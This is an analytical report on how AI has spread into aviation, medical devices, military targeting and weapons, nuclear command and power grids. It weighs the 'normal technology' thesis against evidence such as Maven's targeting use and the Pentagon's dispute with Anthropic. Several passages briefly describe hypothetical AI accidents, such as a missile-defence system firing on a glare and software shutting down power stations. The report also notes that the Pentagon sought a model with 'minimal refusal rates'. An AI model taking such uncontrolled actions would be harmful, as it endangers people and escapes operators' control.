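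Hunt's most relevant finding for defence was that makers of military avionics were even slower to adopt automation than commercial ones. This is weak evidence about drones or targeting software, because the finding was preliminary and concerned aircraft electronics in 2020.

### What regulators allow in flight

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, five years after Hunt's report. The rules cover two levels of AI, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). At Level 1, AI assists a person, and at Level 2, people and AI work as a team. Neither level covers an aircraft that flies itself. Level 1 roughly matches advisory use, and Level 2 seems to fall between advisory use and supervised control.

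Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that the proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised machine learning. EASA intends to add generative AI later, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The proposal therefore offers no way to approve a chatbot for use in the cockpit. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this generic one to the rules for each branch of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the current phase of work lasting until 2027, with advanced automation among the subjects still being explored.

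In a 2026 paper, EASA said it expects an applicant to declare the conditions in which a system will operate, then show that it works safely and reliably within them. That includes testing the system's robustness, monitoring its performance and tracking changes to it. The applicant also has to control how it collects, selects and labels the training data, and ensure that the data are representative. For Taylor's runway camera, this might mean specifying the light and weather in which controllers may rely on it, and showing that the training pictures cover those conditions. The approach addresses the problem of endless possible inputs by restricting where the system may operate.

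The US Federal Aviation Administration is also proceeding in steps. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it favours starting with lower-risk applications and distinguishes models that stop learning before they enter service from models that keep learning in use.

Airliners still appear to fly without machine-learning components on board. The closest thing to an exception may be ACAS X, a system for preventing mid-air collisions. Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* describes it as using advanced algorithms to detect nearby aircraft and recommend manoeuvres to pilots. The system only advises pilots, and its algorithms may not involve machine learning.

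Civil aviation is a good example of a walled-off sector. Companies use AI for maintenance and planning, but specific certification rules keep it from flying airliners, even though cars now drive themselves on public roads. This may change, since regulators are writing rules that would allow AI, beginning with systems that assist people.

### How AI medical devices reach the market

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, and software that diagnoses disease generally counts as a device. AI devices have two main routes to market. A company with a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can request De Novo classification, which creates a new class of device. Later companies can use the 510(k) route, which only requires them to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest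 devices need premarket approval, which requires much more evidence.

BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* explains how De Novo decisions open the 510(k) route. If one company obtains a De Novo classification for software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, its competitors can then claim equivalence to that software. They don't need to provide independent evidence of safety and effectiveness, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

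The FDA had authorised about 1,600 AI devices by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). BioSpace reports over 1,500 for April, 68% of them authorised since 2022. Radiology accounted for 76% of the devices, cardiovascular medicine for 10% and neurology for 4%. Mesko says radiology leads because deep learning is well suited to images.

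These figures count authorisations, which allow companies to sell devices but don't show how many hospitals use them or whether they help patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) examined all the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which recruits patients and then follows them. Twelve had a peer-reviewed publication, and only three had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. TechTarget adds that industry led 32 of the 34 trials and that their designs focused on accuracy. In radiology, the specialty with the most devices, only 1% were linked to a prospective trial.

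A device without a registered trial may still have passed other tests, such as tests on stored scans. But 510(k) clearance is evidently much easier to get than aircraft certification, because it depends mainly on whether a product resembles earlier ones.

The devices have so far mostly detected conditions, sorted urgent cases or supported diagnosis, although BioSpace expects them to move towards guiding treatment. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, primarily in radiology. It also had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Extensive use of AI as an adviser has therefore not replaced radiologists. Only experiments can show how many of a model's errors they catch, and only injury reports and recalls can show how many get through.

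### How the Epic sepsis model failed

Epic sells the records software that many American hospitals use. It also developed a model to predict sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill a patient within hours. Narayanan and Kapoor use the model's failure to show why complex models are hard to validate:

1. Epic trained the model on patient records. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.
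2. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so a prescription was a strong clue that the patient had it. The model was partly inferring the diagnosis from the treatment.
3. Epic validated the model internally. The clue was present there too, so the model looked accurate.
4. Hospitals needed a warning before doctors had recognised the sepsis, when there was no prescription to go by. The model missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

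A hypothetical patient arrives at eight in the morning, gets antibiotics at noon and is diagnosed with sepsis at three. Tested on the finished record, the model would use the noon prescription to help "predict" the diagnosis. But at ten o'clock, when a warning would have been useful, there was no prescription. Testing on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. Somebody had to ask when each piece of information becomes available on a real ward.

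Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why advanced AI spreads slowly where safety matters. It doesn't fit that explanation very well, because hospitals were already using the model when its poor performance became clear. Difficulty in testing delays adoption only if somebody insists on adequate tests before the model is used.

In 2025 the FDA authorised another AI product for suspected sepsis, called TriVerity. It analyses RNA in a patient's blood to help emergency departments distinguish bacterial infections, viral infections and other causes, according to BioSpace. Because TriVerity works from a blood sample, a doctor's suspicions are much less likely to influence its prediction.

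### Note-taking tools and chatbots

Much of the AI that doctors use never goes through the FDA's review of medical devices. In 2016 Congress excluded most administrative software from the legal definition of a medical device, and also some software that gives doctors advice and lets them check the basis for it. A program that turns a consultation into notes usually falls outside the definition. So does a general-purpose chatbot, because the FDA regulates products by their intended use and the chatbot's seller doesn't offer it for diagnosis.

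Doctors have taken up AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors were using AI by 2024, including for transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. The more recent Census figures for health care businesses don't separate diagnostic use from uses such as transcription.

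Transcription is office use and a second opinion is advisory use, but the boundary is not always clear, because if a transcription program writes down the wrong dose, the next doctor may prescribe it. The 12% matter despite their small number because they show that AI can reach advisory use in medicine without anyone certifying it for that purpose, since a doctor can open a chatbot on a phone. This is harder in aviation, where a pilot can't install an uncertified computer in the cockpit.

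In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a possible scale of risk based on how autonomous a device is and how much harm a wrong output could do. The scale runs from devices that only provide information, such as a health risk score, to devices that prescribe medicine by themselves. The FDA also notes that a conversation may drift from information to instructions, and asks whether advice to "talk to your doctor" makes much difference.

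The FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. It may also accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but some failures that a trial might have caught would occur in ordinary care. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, so it has not changed the rules.

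### The "normal technology" argument

Narayanan and Kapoor turned such cases into a general theory in an essay first published in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on the essay, divides AI's development and spread into four stages: new capabilities, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation by organisations and society. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden improvement in AI models need not suddenly change how a hospital works. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread slowly in high-consequence tasks, mainly because of safety limits. They think these limits are already extremely strong, often because regulators enforce them.

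They also argue that carelessness is bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a reputation for caution and the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, which was a big part of why it fell behind. Uber had to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit. The sample is small (these three companies and Tesla), and Waymo may have had other advantages, but the pattern fits Hunt's account of aviation.

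Narayanan and Kapoor think the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI is nuclear power, rather than nuclear weapons, which people often compare AI to. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but they did not race to build reactors, because unsafe reactors mainly endanger a country's own people. A backlash against nuclear power severely limited its growth in many countries. Similarly, a government that allowed unsafe AI in its hospitals would mostly harm its own patients, so it has no obvious reason to race.

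The analogy is weaker for software whose failures are hard to notice. A reactor takes years to build, and a meltdown is hard to hide. But a supplier can add a model to many hospitals' existing software, and when a patient dies after the model misses their sepsis, the death looks much like any other death from sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast between transport and social media implies that companies have more to fear when people can trace the harm. In that respect, a sepsis model may be closer to a social media feed than to an aircraft.

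This may explain part of the difference between aviation and medicine. Doctors quickly adopted AI for notes but rarely used it for second opinions, which supports the theory's main prediction. But the essay gives the FDA's supervision of devices as an example of a strong safety limit. The FDA has authorised hundreds of devices in a few years with almost no evidence about patient outcomes, so its limit seems weaker than the essay implies, at least for software that advises a doctor.

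Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of their critics in their newsletter later in 2025. They argue that the share of doctors who use AI is not good evidence that it is spreading rapidly in risky work, because most tasks are mundane even in a high-risk profession. They consider second opinions a more serious use but a reasonable one, since even an unreliable model can help a doctor spot errors. They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

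Their forecast does not depend on AI progress stalling, so more capable models wouldn't refute it. They describe the core of their theory, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, as almost tautological, so no adoption figure could disprove it. Their prediction that AI will spread slowly in high-consequence tasks is easier to test, and so far it has been more accurate for aviation than for medicine.

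In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) considers whether AI is normal. He agrees that its economic effects have been slow, but thinks its dangers might justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that they never relied on slow diffusion to prevent misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They list hospitals and power grids among the poorly defended systems that will be at real risk, and would rather strengthen those systems than restrict which models companies can release. A hospital that keeps AI out of its wards may therefore avoid accidents with its own AI, but attackers can still use AI against it.

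The essay leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics", so its case for slow diffusion can't be used to predict what armed forces will do. If anything, the nuclear analogy suggests that they will move faster than hospitals and airlines, since countries raced to build nuclear weapons.

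## What armed forces have deployed

Armed forces rarely publish how they use AI in combat, so the evidence consists mostly of officials' remarks, licensing notices, court rulings and a few records that journalists have obtained. Nearly all of it concerns the United States. Military deployments fall outside Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow diffusion, but they test Arnold and Toner's claims.

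The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, uses AI heavily in its offices and in choosing what to bomb. There is much less public evidence about weapons that pick their own targets. Nuclear launch is the one decision that governments have explicitly reserved for people.

### A chatbot for three million people

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform where military personnel, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial language models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it "a giant step toward mass AI adoption across the department" in an email quoted by Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, an opinion piece hostile to the project. Google's Gemini was the first model available. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok followed.

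The reported number of GenAI.mil users rose quickly, from 80,000 to 1.5 million by June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*) and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put weekly use at more than 2 million people (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), though MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports his claim as "up to" 2 million.

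If that is right, about two thirds of the people with access use the platform in a given week. In November 2025, 35% of American workers had used generative AI in the previous week. The military therefore seems to be ahead of the civilian economy in office use, although the two figures are ten months apart and the platform's came from the official who runs it. A weekly user may also have asked only one question that week.

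Some of the other numbers are less reliable. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, which is hard to reconcile with a weekly total of 2 million three months later. The starting figure of 80,000 is Stanley's rough estimate of how many people in the whole department used any AI before GenAI.mil existed.

Much of the AI that armed forces have deployed does ordinary administration. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a chatbot that tells Army recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, cut one cybersecurity task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Another tool cut a routine report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The leader of the team that built both tools gave these figures but no error rates.

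Office use can still endanger operations. MeriTalk quotes a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software. An organisation gives a model its maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans, each properly protected. Somebody asks which units will be least ready to fight in the next 60 days, and the model works out the answer. No single document contained that assessment, so a security system that controls access document by document could miss it.

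### Maven and the choice of targets

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to sort drone video with machine learning. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, became the main contractor. The resulting Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports, maps and supply data in one display. Computer vision picks out objects in the video, and analysts and commanders decide what to do about them.

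This is advisory use, and it closely resembles the fictional targeting system in Arnold and Toner's school-bus scenario.

In May 2024 a five-year contract extended Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Maven had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps at first gave access only to selected units, and only through a secret network. Since 1 October 2026 all its commands, including the reserves, have been able to open accounts on any network they are allowed to use (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Many of these people use Maven for work other than choosing targets. Marines, for example, also file situation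 reports with it.

The American military relied heavily on Maven for targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. Terrill reports officials' claim that they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or more than one every three minutes. Stanley said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Many teams work at once, so these rates don't show how long anyone spent checking a target. The officials didn't say how many of the system's suggestions people rejected or how many of the places they bombed were the wrong targets, and both numbers are needed to judge whether people were really deciding. The officials also didn't say how many targets the military could have struck without Maven, so the totals are poor evidence of how much difference it made.

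Even so, Maven is strong evidence that defence is not walled off from AI. Less than five years after Arnold and Toner's brief, the US military was routinely using AI to help choose bombing targets.

The role of language models in these operations is less clear. The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). "Support" might mean anything from summarising documents to ranking targets. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that the military had also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

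Iran's envoy went further, telling the UN Security Council on 24 November that Maven and Claude had helped to identify and prioritise targets and had provided coordinates for strikes, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). His government is a party to the war, and he relied on published reports, so his speech is not independent confirmation.

Other countries are moving in the same direction, but less detail is public. NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational headquarters in 2025. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors with weapons by 2027. Chinese procurement notices indicate what the People's Liberation Army wants to buy, but they are weak evidence of what its units use.

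### Weapons that act by themselves

For decades, some weapons have fired without a person approving each shot. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy introduced in 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. But it is automation rather than AI, so it isn't evidence that AI has reached autonomous control.

In Ukraine, jamming has encouraged both sides to let software take over part of a drone's flight. By 2025 they were using small drones that work roughly like this:

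1. An operator flies the drone by radio until a target appears on the screen.
2. The operator marks the target.
3. Machine-vision software follows the target and steers the drone through the last stretch, where jamming often breaks the radio link.

A person chooses the target for these drones, but nobody can call off the attack once the link fails. The drones therefore start under supervised control and end under nearly autonomous control, although they do not search for targets of their own.

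It is hard to tell from wreckage whether software or a person chose a target. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator. The report left unclear whether the drones had hit anyone in that mode. Claims about later wars are also hard to verify, because the proof is usually in software settings that only the army and the manufacturer can see.

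American policy restricts autonomous weapons without banning them. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that can select and engage targets on its own generally has to pass realistic tests, and senior officials must review and approve it before development and again before troops receive it. Some systems are exempt from the review, including those that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks under human supervision, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it in urgent cases.

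The directive is an internal policy, so the department that wants the weapons also decides whether to approve them. A defence secretary can rewrite it without congressional approval. This makes it a much weaker barrier than airliner certification, where the regulator is separate from the airlines.

### Classified networks, procurement and testing

Secret military networks have no ordinary internet connection through which to reach commercial chatbots, which run in their makers' data centres. A company can get round this by installing a copy of its model on servers inside the secret network.

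Cloud computing had crossed the same barrier earlier, but more slowly. Amazon began selling cloud services in 2006, won a contract with the Central Intelligence Agency in 2013 and opened a cloud region for top-secret data in 2014. The Pentagon took longer. It tried to give one company a huge contract, faced lawsuits, cancelled the plan in July 2021 and split the work among four companies in December 2022.

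Language models reached classified networks much faster than cloud computing did. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, and in November 2024 it announced with Palantir that defence agencies could use Claude in an Amazon environment approved for secret data. That took under two years, compared with eight for Amazon's cloud. One reason is that cloud companies had already built classified data centres and had them approved, so part of the work of getting a new technology onto classified networks did not have to be repeated.

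On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to deploy AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, its grades for classified data (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). Oracle soon became the eighth company (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). The stated purposes, which range from office use to advisory use, are to combine data, improve commanders' understanding of a situation and assist their decisions.

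In September, the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Classified work must therefore have been running on Claude, which is stronger evidence of use than an agreement alone.

Secure computing power is still scarce, which limits how much AI the military can use on secret data. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said the Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. He wants Congress to fund government-owned centres that contractors would run. More funding could end the shortage.

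Procurement rules can also slow adoption, since a pilot project may lose its funding before it becomes a permanent programme. Maven has largely avoided this problem. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make it a program of record, with an established place in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* puts Maven's contract ceiling at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 and says the military plans to merge fragmented command tools into it. If the older tools disappear, the military will find it harder to do without Maven.

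Testing and oversight have not kept up. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) summarises an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. A council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and still had no charter.

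Officials told the GAO that they had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, and were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Maven gained some 50,000 users while most of the responsible-AI office's posts were empty, which suggests that the office lacked the staff to delay the rollout. Maven may still have been tested, because the military has other testers.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

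Suppliers can also limit defence use of AI by restricting what customers may do with a model, as Anthropic tried to do. In July 2025, the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The sequence of events below comes mainly from Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

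| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic refuses to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration tells federal agencies to stop using its technology. |
| March | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. |
| 1 May | The Pentagon announces its classified-network agreements with seven other companies. |
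| August | A federal judge in California strikes down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one. |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |
| 27 October | Anthropic announces discounts for federal, state and local government bodies. |
| 18 November | The administration urges the full court to refuse. |

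The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that because defence suppliers develop weapons, a model they can't use for that work is a supply chain risk.

Anthropic describes its restrictions more narrowly, as the two bans it refused to lift. According to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that "all lawful use" permits too much, because current law would allow mass surveillance through commercially available data.

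The choice of description matters because a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover a system like Maven, where people order the strikes, but a ban on AI battlefield management might.

In the Washington case, the judges accepted the Pentagon's finding that Claude was "subject to manipulation" by its maker, Anthropic, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version after deployment. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited tasks the model had reportedly refused to do, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

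This reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, since they all train their models and most update them. Anthropic similarly complains in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that the Pentagon did not give it the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required.

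The designation was still in force in late November. In the latest step in the case, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Michael says the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities".

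Whatever the court decides, Anthropic's limits have not kept language models out of military work, because the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. OpenAI has announced prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-risk decisions, but The Decoder reports that legal experts doubt they mean much unless the contract spells them out. Google's agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", according to Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*.

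Outsiders can rarely compare such promises with the contracts. The Intercept, a news site, had to sue for records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon evidently wanted fewer refusals of all kinds, both those that guard against harmful requests and those that wrongly block legitimate ones.

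A supplier's limits restrict a customer only if the customer can't buy a similar product elsewhere. The limits might have worked if all the leading companies had insisted on the same ones.

### Competition and the need for reliable weapons

Arnold and Toner list competitive pressure first among the factors that make severe AI accidents more likely. They expect militaries that fear falling behind to deploy faulty systems, use them recklessly or cut corners on testing and training. A note in their brief quotes Bob Work, who wondered how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

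American officials talk about AI as a race. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development, and Stanley rejected the idea as "unilateral disarmament" in the race with China. In his January memorandum, Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force that would extend America's lead over its adversaries.

The growth of Maven fits this explanation less well. Mazol linked the doubling of its users to the Iran war, and Stanley himself says that the American technology sector is ahead. The immediate cause seems to have been that commanders had thousands of targets to process and found the software useful. If so, a US-Chinese pact to slow AI development might do little to slow the use of AI in wars against weaker countries.

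Commanders also have good reasons for caution, because a weapon that fails may lose a battle or kill their own troops. Hunt's finding that military avionics makers are slow fits this. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that people should treat responsible AI and operationally effective AI as the same thing. On this view, testing helps soldiers fight because they learn from it when they can rely on a system.

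This incentive is strongest when the soldiers who use a system see its failures. A crew quickly notices if its interceptor misses, but an analyst who approves a mistaken target hundreds of miles away may never learn of the mistake, and the people harmed are on the other side. The need for reliability is therefore probably a better safeguard against faulty flight controls than against faulty target lists, and AI has spread quickly in targeting.

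### Nuclear command

Nuclear launch is the clearest case of a military task that governments say they will keep closed to AI. The barrier consists mostly of policy and stated intentions:

- The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is policy, which a new administration can change.
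- Britain promised in its 2022 policy on defence AI to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons. That is also policy.
- In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They stated an intention and signed no treaty.
- Congress included a similar principle in the US defence authorisation act for 2025. It is part of a law, but in the form of a statement of policy, without penalties.

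Nuclear forces have an unusually strong reason to keep these promises, since no commander wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. But outsiders can't inspect the systems to check, and the promises may seem to cover more than they do. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. A president who orders a launch because a model has misread radar data has still made the decision personally. The American pledge of 2022 covers both the order and the information behind it, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision.

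AI could also cause a nuclear war without having any part in launch decisions. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, an American missile-defence system mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and automatically fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders order a retaliatory strike because they believe they are under attack. A ban on AI in launch decisions would not have prevented this strike, since people decided to retaliate.

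## What operators of critical infrastructure have deployed

Operators of power grids, waterworks and railways mostly use AI to forecast demand, find faults and defend their networks against hackers. There are fewer documented cases of AI controlling equipment, and in most of them a mistake does little harm or ordinary controls can take over at once. Banks have gone further, although they too keep AI agents away from most trades and payments.

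These operators publish more than armed forces do, but much of what they publish is good news from companies with something to sell.

### Why plants change their computers slowly

Operational technology has to act on time. Many plants use a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that repeats one cycle many times a second. It reads its sensors, works through instructions written by an engineer, and sets valves, motors or switches. For instance, if a tank is 90% full, the controller closes the inlet valve. An engineer can read and test that instruction, but nobody can read a neural network in the same way, and a large one may not produce its answer within the time the cycle allows.

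While an office can replace its laptops every few years and update them overnight, a controller may stay in service for 20 years or more because replacing it can mean stopping the plant and testing everything again. Many older controllers also carry out any command that reaches them, since their designers assumed no outsider could send one. Utilities therefore try to keep them on separate networks.

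The main government advice on putting AI into such plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies use the Purdue model to sort a utility's computers into layers.

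| Layer | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and devices that move valves or switches | None directly; the sensors supply data for models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Screens and supervisory systems for one process | Early warnings of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Monitoring and records for the whole site | Maintenance predictions; recommendations to operators |
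| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents for business tasks; analysis of exported plant data |

The examples include potential as well as established uses, so they don't show how common each one is. But CISA states that some modern controllers already run small predictive models, so a modest form of AI has reached the layer that operates equipment. Operators typically use language models only in their offices.

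The agencies want plants to send data outwards without giving the AI a permanent way back in. For a power station's generator, that could work as follows:

1. Sensors record the generator's temperature and vibration.
2. The plant sends a copy of the readings to the office network over a link that carries nothing back.
3. A model compares the readings with those that preceded earlier breakdowns.
4. A maintenance planner reads the model's prediction and decides whether to send an engineer.

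This is advisory use. The model can waste money or miss a fault, but it can't open a valve.

False alarms are still a problem, and the agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose 5 of a company's 1,000 generators will fail in the next month. A model that catches four of them and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones will raise about 24 alarms, 20 of them false, and engineers may stop paying attention to the alarms.

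The agencies' advice is stricter for AI that controls equipment. They say operators should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. They also say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, and warn that when AI acts directly on equipment, a problem can escalate before anybody notices it.

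All this is guidance, with no penalty for ignoring it. Technical standards may be a firmer obstacle. IEC 61508, the international standard behind many industrial safety systems, lists AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. That entry is older than today's neural networks and covers only one technique, but an engineer who wanted to use a learned model in an emergency shutdown system would need to justify the choice carefully. CISA notes that AI may not meet the safety certifications infrastructure requires, and that existing AI standards mostly suit office systems.

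A utility can also end up with AI on its plant network without its managers deciding to adopt it, because manufacturers now build AI into some plant devices. These devices may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to insist that manufacturers describe any AI in a product and provide a way to turn it off.

### Electricity grids

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid that serves more than 27 million customers. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning. One forecasts battery charge and the power that large flexible customers will draw, and the other detects anomalies in market prices. Neither controls a power line or a generator. ERCOT describes real-time recommendations to its control room as a possible future use of AI.

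ERCOT says it is cautious because language models lack training in the physics of power systems and give probabilistic answers, which makes them unreliable for critical work. It adds that engineers hesitate to trust a recommendation from a model whose reasoning they can't follow.

American grid companies must obey reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Congress made these enforceable through the Energy Policy Act of 2005, as POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) recounts. The standards contain no general ban on AI, but they require certified people to staff the control-room positions from which companies run the high-voltage grid in real time. A company therefore couldn't simply hand those positions to software, though this requirement doesn't stop it from using a forecasting model.

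Tesla sells software called Autobidder that uses machine learning and other mathematical methods to decide when to charge a battery and when to sell its power. By 2020 it was in use at the Hornsdale battery in South Australia. Under the rules of Australia's electricity market, the owner submits bids, and the market operator sends back a target for each five-minute period. Within those limits the software trades and runs the battery by itself, which is close to autonomous control.

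Autobidder is the nearest real counterpart to OptiVolt, the software that shuts down power stations in Arnold and Toner's scenario. It could do much less harm, because Hornsdale's capacity is about 150 megawatts, a battery can switch between charging and discharging in a fraction of a second, and the market operator still balances the whole grid. Its use is evidence that the electricity sector in general is not walled off from AI, but not that the central control room is open to it.

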